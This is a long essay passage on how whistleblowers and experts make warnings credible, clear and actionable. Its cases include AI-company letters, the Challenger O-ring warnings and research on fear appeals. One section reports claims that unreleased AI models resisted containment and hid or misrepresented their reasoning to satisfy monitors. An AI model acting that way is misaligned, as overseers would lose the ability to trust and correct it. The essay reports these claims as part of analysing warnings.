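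The signers warned of harms ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction through loss of control over AI. They argued that companies knew much more about these risks than they had to disclose, and that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave employees little help against confidentiality agreements, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and no law yet covered many of the risks.

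The signers asked the companies for four things. The first was to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested shares. The second was to create a verifiably anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The third was to let employees raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. The fourth was not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signers accepted that employees should try the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed.

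Three of the best-known researchers in AI, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. They could support its warning about the risks, but none of them worked at OpenAI, so they could not confirm what it was like to raise concerns there.

*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, describes what followed. The initiative helps people inside AI companies raise concerns. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She also pointed to an anonymous phone line for concerns, opened that April, and to a new safety committee. The signers, however, had asked for a route to regulators and independent experts as well as an internal one. Google did not respond to reporters.

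OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy forbids retaliation, and its current version confirms that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI objects that the protections may not be legally binding and that the policy does not clearly separate the reporting process from the company's executives and lawyers. As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full policy.

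OpenAI had already announced the clearest change, the end of its ban on criticism by former employees, in May, so that change can't be credited to the letter. Anthropic had similar terms in its severance agreements, and one of its founders later wrote that it had begun removing them on June 1, three days before the letter appeared. Lawmakers took up the subject afterwards. Five senators wrote to OpenAI in July 2024, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025. California's SB 53 became law that September, though an earlier California bill had already contained similar protections.

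The missing names probably did the letter little harm. Its main factual claim was that restrictive agreements existed, and reporters had already published some of them. The argument about risk did not depend on who made it. The four current OpenAI employees gave evidence, as former colleagues could not, that people still at the company shared the concern. But readers could not tell whether those four worked on safety or in an unrelated department, or how many colleagues they spoke for.

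The named signers and their lawyer, the Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig, gave readers some reason to believe the anonymous signers were real, because a fake signature would have damaged the reputations of everyone named. Nanda signed openly and still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, which suggests that an employee could do so and keep his job. But he was one person at a different company, and his experience may not have reassured anyone at OpenAI.

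### When a reporter vouches for the source

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, relied on confidential sources for a more alarming claim. The article, which the news site Axios published on November 24, 2026, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

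The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

Mills could question these people, although readers could not. A reporter can confirm where a source works, ask how she knows something, compare her account with a colleague's and ask to see documents. Readers have to trust that the reporter did this well, and they have some reason to, because a news organisation that publishes invented or careless claims about two large companies risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. One liar or angry employee is also unlikely to account for a whole story with more than two dozen sources.

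Such vetting is much better at establishing that the sources are real than that they are right. Some of them worked outside the two companies, and readers could not tell how many of the rest had seen the tests themselves. If most of them had heard about the same few tests, their agreement adds little to what those tests showed. Readers also could not tell what "many employees" meant. Alarmed people are probably more willing to talk to a reporter, so even 25 worried sources can't show what share of several thousand employees agrees with them.

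In the statements Mills quoted, the companies did not deny the central claim. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. These answers don't show how badly the models behaved, but they make it more likely that the debate is real, since a company would have an obvious reason to deny a baseless story that could frighten customers and investors.

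Some of the report's support was public. Mills mentioned the attack on Hugging Face, which involved unreleased models, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that three Anthropic researchers had expressed similar fears under their own names in September. The new material in November was mostly the account of the internal tests, the part readers were least able to check. An outside evaluator with access to the models could settle more of this than another two dozen unnamed employees.

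Confidential sources often have a good reason to be vague, because the details that would most help to convince an outsider are often the ones most likely to expose the source. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, OpenAI's security team built a special version of ChatGPT that could search the company's internal messages, e-mails and documents. When the team gave it news articles containing leaked information, it helped identify which employees had had access to that information. If a source describes a test that only eight people saw, such a tool narrows the search to those eight people.

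### Whether being named makes the difference

In March 2026 AIWI reviewed the cases of six AI and technology employees who had spoken out under their own names. Besides Kokotajlo and Haugen, they were Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru of Google, Lukasz Krupski of Tesla and Shane Jones of Microsoft. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* reports that "in every case, some form of company-level change resulted". For example, Google ended a secret project to build a censored search engine for China after Poulson resigned over it, and Microsoft updated the safety features of an image generator after Jones publicly complained about it.

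This finding doesn't show whether giving her name would help an employee, although she might find it encouraging. AIWI found more than 70 cases and published only those most relevant to AI safety or to leading AI companies. The public records it searched are also less likely to include people whose complaints led to nothing, as are the famous cases that Beri and Baker studied.

AIWI also defined success so broadly that a perfect score was close to guaranteed. It counted public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact on the company, and almost any whistleblower well known enough for a case study has brought it some scrutiny. AIWI invited the whistleblowers to review their case studies but did not contact the companies, which might have given other reasons for the changes. It also has an interest in the result, because it wants more insiders to come forward.

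Even where a company clearly changed its conduct, the whistleblower's name may not have been the reason. Poulson's colleagues at Google also protested against the search engine. Anybody with access to Microsoft's image generator could try the prompts that worried Jones. Facebook suspended its Instagram plan for children before the public knew Haugen's name. The case AIWI lists under Kokotajlo includes the Right to Warn letter, and nearly half of that letter's signers were anonymous.

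AIWI's collection also describes 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 that it calls anonymous, although journalists knew at least some of the sources. In one, an unnamed employee was the source for a Reuters report on a 200-page Meta document that permitted chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. The change was at least as clear as in most of the named cases, and having a document seems to have mattered more than having a named source.

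AIWI probably gives some of these disclosures too much credit as well. French police raided the offices of Elon Musk's xAI days after the Washington Post published former employees' accounts of the company's chatbot. AIWI lists the raid among the story's consequences, but police seldom prepare a raid in a few days, so an investigation was probably already under way.

To isolate the effect of naming the whistleblower, a researcher would need to compare similar named and anonymous disclosures, including those that failed. A regulator's files could supply them. Beri and Baker recommend that a future office for AI whistleblowers accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. If that office also recorded the outcome of every tip, it could compare anonymous and named tips about the same kinds of problem.

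### Waiting for a second witness

The non-profit Psst runs an encrypted safe meant for people who would never be the first to speak but might be willing to follow someone else. According to Psst, a depositor can have her information sent to its legal team, or keep it encrypted unless it matches another deposit. If it does, she can talk to a lawyer about what to do next.

In *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, the Applied Social Media Lab at Harvard University describes prototype tools it has built for anonymous reporting. One confirms that LinkedIn has verified a whistleblower's work e-mail address without collecting her name, which gives her some standing while keeping her anonymous. Another encrypts each report, splits it into fragments and stores them on independent servers. The servers release the fragments to the intended recipient only when enough matching reports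 have arrived, so nobody has to trust a single server to keep the secret.

Jennifer Gibson, Psst's co-founder, has also planned a version in which secure language models would match reports. She told TIME the aim was that even she would not see a report unless it had a match.

Whether waiting for a match helps depends on how many people saw the problem. Suppose each witness has a 5% chance of speaking out alone but a 20% chance of using the safe, which releases the reports once two people have deposited them. If the witnesses decide independently, the chances are as follows.

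| Number of witnesses | Chance that at least one speaks out alone | Chance that at least two use the safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 23% | 26% |
| 10 | 40% | 62% |

With ten witnesses, the safe makes a disclosure much more likely and provides a second account. With only two, it makes a disclosure less likely, even though each witness is four times as willing to use it. A company that lets only a few people see its most worrying test results would therefore weaken the system.

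A match also doesn't prove that two reports support each other. In ASML's prototype, two reports match if they carry the same company name and type of issue. One employee might write about a model that evaded its monitoring and another about poor security in a data centre, and both could choose the label "AI safety", so somebody still has to read the reports to check. Two people who saw the same event could also choose different labels, and their reports would never match.

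Waiting for a colleague to come forward is a bigger problem for warnings than for reports of past fraud. Evidence of last year's false accounts may survive the wait, but a warning about a model that the company will release next week would be useless after the release. An employee who expects harm soon, or who believes she is the only witness, would do better to send her information straight to Psst's lawyers.

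## Clarity: saying what will happen, when and on what evidence

An employee who takes her warning straight to a lawyer or a regulator still has to make them understand it. A clear warning states what harm she expects and when, what evidence she has, how confident she is and what she is asking for. The recipient must also be able to repeat these points correctly, because the first person to hear a warning seldom makes the final decision. A manager may have to condense an hour's explanation into two sentences at the end of a meeting.

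An engineer at a nuclear plant might write: "The backup cooling pump failed two of its last five tests. If the main pump breaks down too, the core could overheat within hours. I put the chance of that this winter at about 1%. Please shut the reactor down for a week so we can replace the backup." The note has all five elements, and a manager could repeat it to the plant's owner without knowing anything about pumps.

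A warning can be clear without being eloquent or certain. A speaker can bring an audience to tears and leave it unable to say what she wants anyone to do, whereas the engineer makes her request clear in a rather dull note. She thinks there will probably be no accident this winter, and she gives the odds. A colleague who calls the plant a disaster waiting to happen sounds more certain but gives the owner less information.

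### Roger Boisjoly and the O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, had built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings, a primary one and a backup. Pressure opened the joints slightly at ignition, and the rings had to spring out to fill the gap, which rubber does more slowly when it is cold. On that freezing morning the rings in one joint failed to seal, and burning gas escaped through the side of the rocket.

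The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, traced the warnings back more than a year. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had inspected the boosters from a launch in January 1985, the coldest until then. Thiokol calculated that the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas had blown past the primary rings in two joints and turned the grease behind them black. In later bench tests, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal as the gap opened, one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

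On July 31, 1985, after another flight on which a primary ring had never sealed, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would mean "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a team to work on the problem at once. A manager in applied mechanics added his agreement, according to the copy published by the Online Ethics Center.

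The memo does well on most of the five elements. It names the harm as loss of life, cites a particular flight as evidence, puts the odds of failure at about 50-50 if the fault recurred in the wrong place, and makes a request. It is weakest on timing, because it demands immediate action without saying when a failure might come, and it does not mention cold.

Lund announced a task force three weeks later, so the memo got Boisjoly the team he had asked for, but he had not asked anyone to stop flying. By October he was complaining that managers gave the team too little support, and his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report on its delays with the word "HELP!" In August, Thiokol had told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good backup seal was "most critical" and also that it was safe to continue flying, so a listener could have repeated either message.

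### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters predicted a temperature in the high twenties Fahrenheit (about −2°C) for the next morning's Challenger launch. Thiokol's engineers raised concerns, and at 5:45 p.m. they spoke by phone with officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. According to the Presidential Commission's chronology, Thiokol thought the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood of Marshall took this as a recommendation to delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only "some questions and issues" on the same call that somebody should look into.

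A second call began at about 8:45 p.m. Thiokol had faxed 13 charts, some of them handwritten, and Boisjoly recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that the engineers had prepared in a hurry. He warned the others that cold would harden the rings and slow their sealing. In his later testimony, he compared this to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. When they asked him to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so, but that the launch would be "away from goodness". Somebody pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight in October, when the rings were at 75°F. Lund then presented the engineers' conclusion that the shuttle should not launch with the rings below 53°F.

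George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the reasoning. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer, and the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the black grease. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that it recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

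Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it somehow ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail. The engineers could not have met that demand however clearly they spoke, because their claim was that the risk had grown by an unknown amount. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, made this point to Boisjoly at the hearings. Five of the six joints between segments held on the day, so a proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

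Thiokol's request may have hurt its case more than its evidence did. In the afternoon the company wanted to wait a few hours, but by evening it was proposing a minimum temperature, which Mulloy took as a new rule for every launch. He testified that with such a limit "we may not be able to launch until next April". The written recommendation concerned only this flight, but the engineers had justified it with a temperature limit that could apply to any flight, so a NASA manager could reasonably ask what it would mean for the next one.

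A warning has to stay clear when other people repeat it. At 5 a.m. Mulloy told Marshall's director that Thiokol had raised a concern about the temperature and that the two sides had resolved it. The launch director, Gene Thomas, and three other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that with that information "we wouldn't have launched" below 53°F. He said this after seven people had died, when any other answer would have been uncomfortable, but the figure of 53 was simple enough for anyone to have passed on to him.

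### Whether a better chart would have stopped it

Edward Tufte, an American authority on the display of data, blames the charts, and goes through most of the 13 in *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, a chapter of a book he published in 1997. The charts' title page named no author, so readers did not know whom to call or whose reputation to weigh. One chart split the damage into six kinds of description. Almost none of the charts showed temperature and damage together, and they gave temperatures for only two of the shuttle's 24 earlier flights, 53°F and 75°F. A reader could therefore reply that gas had got past the rings on both the coldest rocket and the hottest.

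The full record is far more persuasive. By the Presidential Commission's count, all four flights with rings at 63°F or below had suffered heat damage or leaking gas, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with problems is:

7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003, or about 1 in 300

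This exaggerates a little, because the analyst chooses the cutoff between cold and warm flights after seeing the results. Tufte plotted all 24 flights on one graph and extended the temperature axis down to the forecast, 37 degrees colder than any flight without damage. He concluded that if the engineers had shown such a graph, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

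Boisjoly co-wrote the reply, so he was defending his own conduct. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) say the engineers could not have drawn the graph because they did not have the temperatures. Boisjoly had asked for them in September 1985, along with other data, and received nothing. They also say Tufte measured the wrong thing. His score adds up every kind of damage, whereas the engineers feared one event, gas blowing past a ring that had not sealed. On that measure the warm flight supported the engineers, because it left light gray soot over 30 to 40 degrees of the joint's circumference, while the cold flight left black grease over 80 and 110 degrees in two joints.

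Robison and colleagues also accuse Tufte of mixing air temperatures with ring temperatures. The commission described all of the figures as ring temperatures, so he may not have made that mistake. But their first point is strong, and it means the engineers should be criticized for missing data rather than for confusion. Robison and colleagues concede that the presentation could have been better.

According to their reconstruction, the engineers believed that no shuttle should fly at any temperature until somebody had found and fixed the fault. NASA had decided in August to keep flying, so the engineers felt unable to say this again and argued instead for a limit of 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flight experience. Although easy to repeat, this limit was hard to defend, because it was only the temperature of the most alarming flight so far, and four test rockets had fired without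 leaks at 47°F to 50°F. The people who received the warning were debating a compromise without knowing what the engineers believed.

After years in the archives, the sociologist Diane Vaughan came to doubt that better wording or graphs could have changed much. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes a sequence that recurred over many flights. Engineers found damage to the rings and treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and each safe return became a reason to accept slightly more damage next time. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Managers and engineers did it together, and before the last night Boisjoly had also agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

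Her account also changes how the 1985 memo reads. At NASA, "catastrophe" was an official category for ranking the effects of a failure, and it included more than 700 shuttle parts, though to an outsider it sounds like the strongest word an engineer could choose. The managers who received the memo therefore saw a correct statement of what everyone knew about the part. People who wanted to convey real alarm used euphemisms, such as saying that they would have "a bad day". How clear a word is depends on how its readers use it, and the commission, which read the memo after the accident, did not use "catastrophe" as NASA's managers did.

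Vaughan found that the organisation also shortened its warnings as they moved up the hierarchy. Day-long arguments at the lowest level of review reached the top as two pages and ten minutes. According to the Presidential Commission, an 18-page briefing on the rings in February 1985 said that low temperature had made leaks more likely. By the time it reached NASA headquarters, it was a single page that called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature.

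People objected loudly and for hours that night, which is a difficulty for her version too. She replies that fifteen working engineers were on the call, and that the commission distorted the picture by calling as witnesses only the seven who had opposed the launch. The pattern she describes recurred. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, Vaughan noted that the programme's manager held up a piece of foam like the one that had struck it and said, "We were comfortable with it."

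Tufte's graph would probably have helped, because it answers the objection about the warm flight, and Thiokol's managers said they changed their minds because the data were inconclusive. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* likewise says that the engineers had too little data to persuade NASA. But Tufte seems wrong to be certain that nobody would have dared to launch. Marshall had known the results of the bench tests since August and kept flying. The engineers had also won the argument once without his graph, since Hardy would not launch over Thiokol's objection, but they lost it half an hour later when their own managers changed their minds.

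The engineers could also have given a clearer warning from what they already knew. They could have said that the coldest launch so far had let hot gas past the primary seal, that the next morning would be more than 20 degrees colder, that nobody knew whether the backup seal would hold, and that the crew would die if it did not, so the launch should wait for a warmer day. Much of this was in the charts and the discussion, but never in one place where a tired official could have read it out at 5 a.m.

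### Numbers, ranges and words

Boisjoly had no number to give. Many experts who do have one don't share it, because they fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. The psychologists Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments, published in 2020, with 5,780 participants. Some people read a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed in Britain. Others read the same figure with a range around it, or with a sentence saying that it could be somewhat higher or lower. The range reduced trust only slightly or not at all, while the vague sentence reduced it more.

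These were figures about the present, and people may react differently to a range around a catastrophe. Still, Gustafson and Rice reviewed experiments on science communication the same year and found a compatible pattern. Error ranges and probabilities did not generally reduce trust and sometimes increased it, while disagreement among experts usually did reduce it. A whistleblower can therefore say "between 5% and 20%" without losing much trust, but she will lose more if a colleague with the same credentials says "practically zero".

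Readers can interpret a probability expressed in words very differently. In 1951 the CIA circulated an estimate that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to write it, recalled in 1964 that a State Department official had asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official because he had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

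A gap that wide can reverse a decision. If a precaution costs a third as much as the harm it would prevent, it is worth taking when the harm is more than about 33% likely. A reader who takes "serious possibility" to mean 65% should therefore act, while one who takes it to mean 20% should not, and the two may never discover that they read the phrase differently.

Readers often misjudge words such as "likely" even when they are given definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, uses "likely" for a probability above 66% and "very likely" for one above 90%. In 2009 Budescu, Broomell and Por gave volunteers sentences from its reports and asked what probability each expressed. The answers were much closer to 50% than the definitions allow, even when the volunteers had the definitions to hand. Printing the numbers beside the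 words in each sentence worked better. Readers who saw only "very likely" tended to greatly underestimate the probability, which is a serious error if the sentence is a warning.

### Two short statements about AI

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement in May 2023. It said "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

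When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he gave specific reasons in a series of posts on X. He had jointly led the superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI much more capable than people. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

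| Element | Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Leike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Present: human extinction, but not how it would happen | Partly present: machines smarter than people are "inherently dangerous" to build, but he names no outcome |
| Timing | Missing | Mostly missing: he wants preparation for the next generations of models |
| Evidence | Missing | Partly present: his team's trouble getting computing power, without figures |
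| Confidence | Missing: a "risk" can be of any size | Mostly missing: he is "concerned" that OpenAI is not on course |
| Request | Partly present: a level of priority, but no action and nobody to take it | Partly present: OpenAI should spend much more effort on safety, but he does not say how much |

The 2023 statement is very easy to repeat. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out word for word in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. It mostly covers the harm and its rank among other harms, and leaves out how and when AI might cause a disaster. This omission was useful because people who disagreed on those points could sign the same sentence. The public learned from it that many experts took extinction seriously, which was news to most people in 2023, but it contained no proposal that a legislator could vote on.

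Leike's posts came closer to being a whistleblower's warning because he had observed the shortage of computing power from inside the company. The claim was also checkable, since in July 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Had Leike written that the team received, say, a quarter of what the company promised, any reporter could have asked OpenAI about it. He gave no figure, perhaps because he still had a duty of confidentiality. Fortune reported within days, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had not kept the promise. Sam Altman answered the posts by agreeing that the company had "a lot more to do", which he could say without admitting to anything because the complaint was so general.

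### When a clear warning is less accurate

Leike could have been clearer by being more exact. In other cases, clarity and exactness conflict, because people forget or cut the qualifications that make a warning accurate.

At a public hearing on Challenger, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring in a clamp, put it in ice water, and showed that the rubber did not spring back when he took it out. The demonstration was on the news that night and on the front page of the New York Times. Tufte complains that it proved little, since the clamp or the water, rather than the cold, might have made the rubber lose its spring. A proper experiment needed a second piece in warm water. Feynman acknowledged this that afternoon, telling the hearing that "this is not the way to do such experiments". The simplification did no harm, because he was right about the rubber and better evidence than his already existed,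 but a scientist who was wrong could have given an equally vivid demonstration.

Journalists sometimes cut details from a warning. Evan Hubinger gave the harm, the timing and his confidence in one short sentence when he forecast a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. Axios reported in its headline that insiders warned AI "could" kill all humans, which is true whether the chance is 90% or one in a million. Writers can't prevent this, but they can make it harder by putting the number in the same sentence as the harm. When someone announces a resignation in a thread of short posts, as Leike and Jacob Coxon both did, strangers are likely to share one post without the others.

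A hedged warning is easier to defend later, but some hedges make a warning impossible to test. No outcome would contradict "AI could cause a catastrophe." A decade without a catastrophe wouldn't contradict "There is a 10% chance by 2036" either, but that warning gives a probability and a date, so a listener can compare it with the speaker's other forecasts and see whether events she calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten.

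Some evidence suggests that giving a number also protects the speaker's credibility. Jenkins and Harris had people read forecasts of natural hazards and then told them what happened. When an "unlikely" event occurred, forecasters who had given a number lost less credibility than those who had used only the word. Readers seem to take "unlikely" to mean that the event won't happen, and "20%" to mean that it might.

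A recipient deciding whether to delay a launch or a new model needs the number more than any other part of the warning, because she has to weigh it against the drawbacks of waiting. Lawyers may still think it prudent to leave the number out, and campaigners may think the warning is more forceful without it.

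## Whether the audience can act on the warning

People can act on a warning only if they can take a step that would reduce the harm and know what that step is. Even then, a manager who accepts the engineer's 1% estimate may still have to decide whether a week's shutdown is worth it. A villager who learns that the dam upstream may burst tonight can drive uphill. If he learns instead that two distant countries may fight a nuclear war this year, he may believe it just as firmly and still go to work as usual, because he knows of nothing he can do to reduce the harm.

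### When a step is worth its cost

A recipient who wants the best result on average should take a step when:

probability of the harm × loss × share of the loss the step would prevent > cost of the step

Suppose the harm would cause a loss of $1 billion and the step to prevent it costs $50 million. The better the step works, the less likely the harm has to be for the step to be worth its cost.

| Share of the loss the step would prevent | The step is worth taking if the harm is more likely than |
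|---|---|
| All of it | 5% |
| Half | 10% |
| A tenth | 50% |
| A twenty-fifth | never worth taking |

In the last row, the step would save at most 40 and cost 50, so the recipient should not take it even if she is certain that the harm is coming. More evidence would not help a whistleblower in this situation, who needs either to suggest a step that would save more than it costs or to find a recipient who can take one.

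The listener whose estimate rose from 2% to 17% after hearing one good witness should pay the 50 only for a step that prevents more than about 29% of the loss. A second independent witness would raise her estimate to 67%, and then a step that prevents 8% would be enough. Finding a more effective step can therefore help a warning as much as finding another witness, and it may be easier.

Often the best first step is to check. Suppose an inspection costs 1 and reliably shows whether the danger is real, in time for a repair that costs 50 and prevents the whole loss of 1,000. If the danger is real, the repair saves 950 after its cost, so the inspection is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 950, or about 0.1%. A listener who puts the probability at 2% should therefore pay for the inspection but not yet for the repair. The SEC staff who never sent their letter about Madoff's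 options faced much the same choice, and sending it would have cost very little.

The result also depends on who applies the rule, because the person who pays for a step is often not the person it protects. If a company would bear only a tenth of the loss from an accident, a fully effective step might be worth paying for to society when the probability of an accident is above 5%, but to the company only when it is above 50%. The company's managers and its critics could therefore agree on all the facts about the danger and still disagree about what to do. A law that made the company pay for all of the damage would lower its threshold to 5% without changing anyone's beliefs about the danger.

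### What people do when they hear a warning

Disaster researchers have studied how people respond to official warnings of floods, hurricanes and chemical leaks. Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies for the American government's disaster agency. They describe a typical sequence in which people hear a warning, work out what it means, decide whether to believe it, decide whether it applies to them, and only then choose what to do. A family that has decided to leave may still be unable to act on that decision, for example because a pet is missing.

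Most people also check a warning with somebody else before they act on it, which is the main reason telephone lines jam after an emergency announcement. They check more when they think they have plenty of time, and less when the first warning was specific or they have already heard it several times.

The warnings that worked best told people exactly what to do. Advice to "get to high ground" is too vague, because one household's high ground may be lower than another's basement. Mileti and Sorensen suggest naming a landmark, such as ground higher than the top of City Hall. They also want officials to recommend an action firmly even when the danger is uncertain. For example, officials can admit that they don't know whether a skyscraper contains a bomb and still tell everyone to leave.

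They argue that an emergency warning does not have to be short, contrary to common belief. People who may be in danger want a lot of information, and if the warning leaves gaps, they ask neighbours, who may say that the area never floods. This limits the case for warnings that are easy to repeat. A short version helps a message get through an organisation, but the person who has to act on it needs the details.

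Much of this evidence comes from studies that each covered a single disaster and used simple statistics, and the warnings came from authorities that people already knew. A whistleblower has less standing than the weather service, so her audience will probably check her warning even more.

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) sets out the questions that people typically try to answer before they protect themselves. They ask whether the threat is real and whether they need protection from it, then what they could do, which option is best, and whether they have to do it now. Believing the warning answers only the first of these questions. People who get stuck on a later one tend to look for more information, and may keep looking until it is too late.

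A warning that includes a remedy can still leave people unsure what to do. Notices about contaminated drinking water often tell residents to boil it, but don't explain whether they also need boiled water for brushing their teeth, making ice or washing dishes.

Deciding whether to act now is hardest when a warning has no deadline. Many people wait until the last minute to flee a hurricane, even though forecasters can say roughly when it will arrive. People procrastinate more about earthquakes, for which scientists may be able to say only that a damaging one has a 67% chance of striking within 30 years. Evan Hubinger's forecast of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade also gives a probability but no date, so it gives readers who believe it no particular reason to act this week.

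Lindell and Perry also found that people's opinions of a remedy can matter more than how dangerous they think the hazard is. People were more likely to adopt precautions that they thought were effective and useful for other purposes. The cost of a precaution made little measurable difference, but the studies mostly covered cheap ones, such as storing water or strapping furniture to a wall. They don't show that cost would matter as little to a company deciding whether to delay a product.

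Whether people act on a warning also depends on who they think is responsible for acting. Early researchers attributed poor earthquake preparation among Californians and others to a belief that coping with earthquakes was the federal government's job.

People who felt personally responsible prepared more. Similarly, a citizen who thinks only governments or AI companies can deal with dangerous AI may agree with a warning but leave the problem to them.

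### Fear without a remedy

A whistleblower with no remedy might hope that fear alone will make people act. Psychologists have tested hundreds of fear appeals, which are messages, mostly about health, that try to change people's behaviour by frightening them.

One influential theory, by the communication researcher Kim Witte, predicts that frightened people will try to control the danger if they think that a remedy works and that they can carry it out. If they doubt either, they will try to control their fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or resenting whoever raised it.

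In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, Witte and Allen (2000) pooled the research and concluded that strong fear combined with a weak remedy produced the most defensive reactions. The strength of a fear appeal had a correlation of 0.14 with attitudes in line with the message, 0.11 with intentions, 0.15 with behaviour and 0.20 with defensive reactions. People who reacted defensively were also less likely to follow the advice. But threat and remedy each contributed separately, without the significant interaction one would expect if fear helped only people who had a remedy.

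*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. Fear appeals moved people toward the recommended attitude or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, which puts the average person who saw the frightening message ahead of about 61% of those who did not. Messages worked better when they assured people that the recommended action was effective or that they could carry it out. Even without that assurance, the paper found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

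The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different outcomes. Tannenbaum and colleagues measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour, while Witte and Allen also measured denial and avoidance. A frightening message could make some people quit smoking and others stop reading about cancer, and still have a positive effect on average. But in 2013 a third team, led by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, found that fear changed behaviour only when people were highly confident that the remedy would work and that they could carry it out. That comparison rested on six studies, so Tannenbaum's larger analysis deserves more weight on whether fear backfires.

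*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated telling people that a remedy works from telling them that they can carry it out, which earlier reviews had mostly lumped together. Across 158 comparisons, fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 standard deviations when they stated that the remedy works, and 0.18 when they did not mention whether it does. Telling people that they could carry it out made no significant difference. A whistleblower with limited space should therefore probably explain why the proposed step would work rather than encourage the audience.

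These experiments may understate how poorly frightening messages work when there is no remedy. A smoker who reads a frightening leaflet that doesn't mention quitting already knows that he can quit. Most people who read that AI may kill everyone know of no such remedy. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health. Those about the environment or society, which are closer to warnings about AI, had the smallest average effect of any topic, at 0.06. That average comes from only 11 comparisons, but it is a reason for caution about applying results on cancer screening to a danger that one person can't avoid alone.

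Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better when they asked for a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated. Asking people to call a senator before Thursday's vote may therefore work better than asking them to stay concerned about AI.

### What each recipient can do

Whistleblowers can usually choose whom to tell, and that choice determines what can be done about the warning. The cases so far give some idea of how long those steps take.

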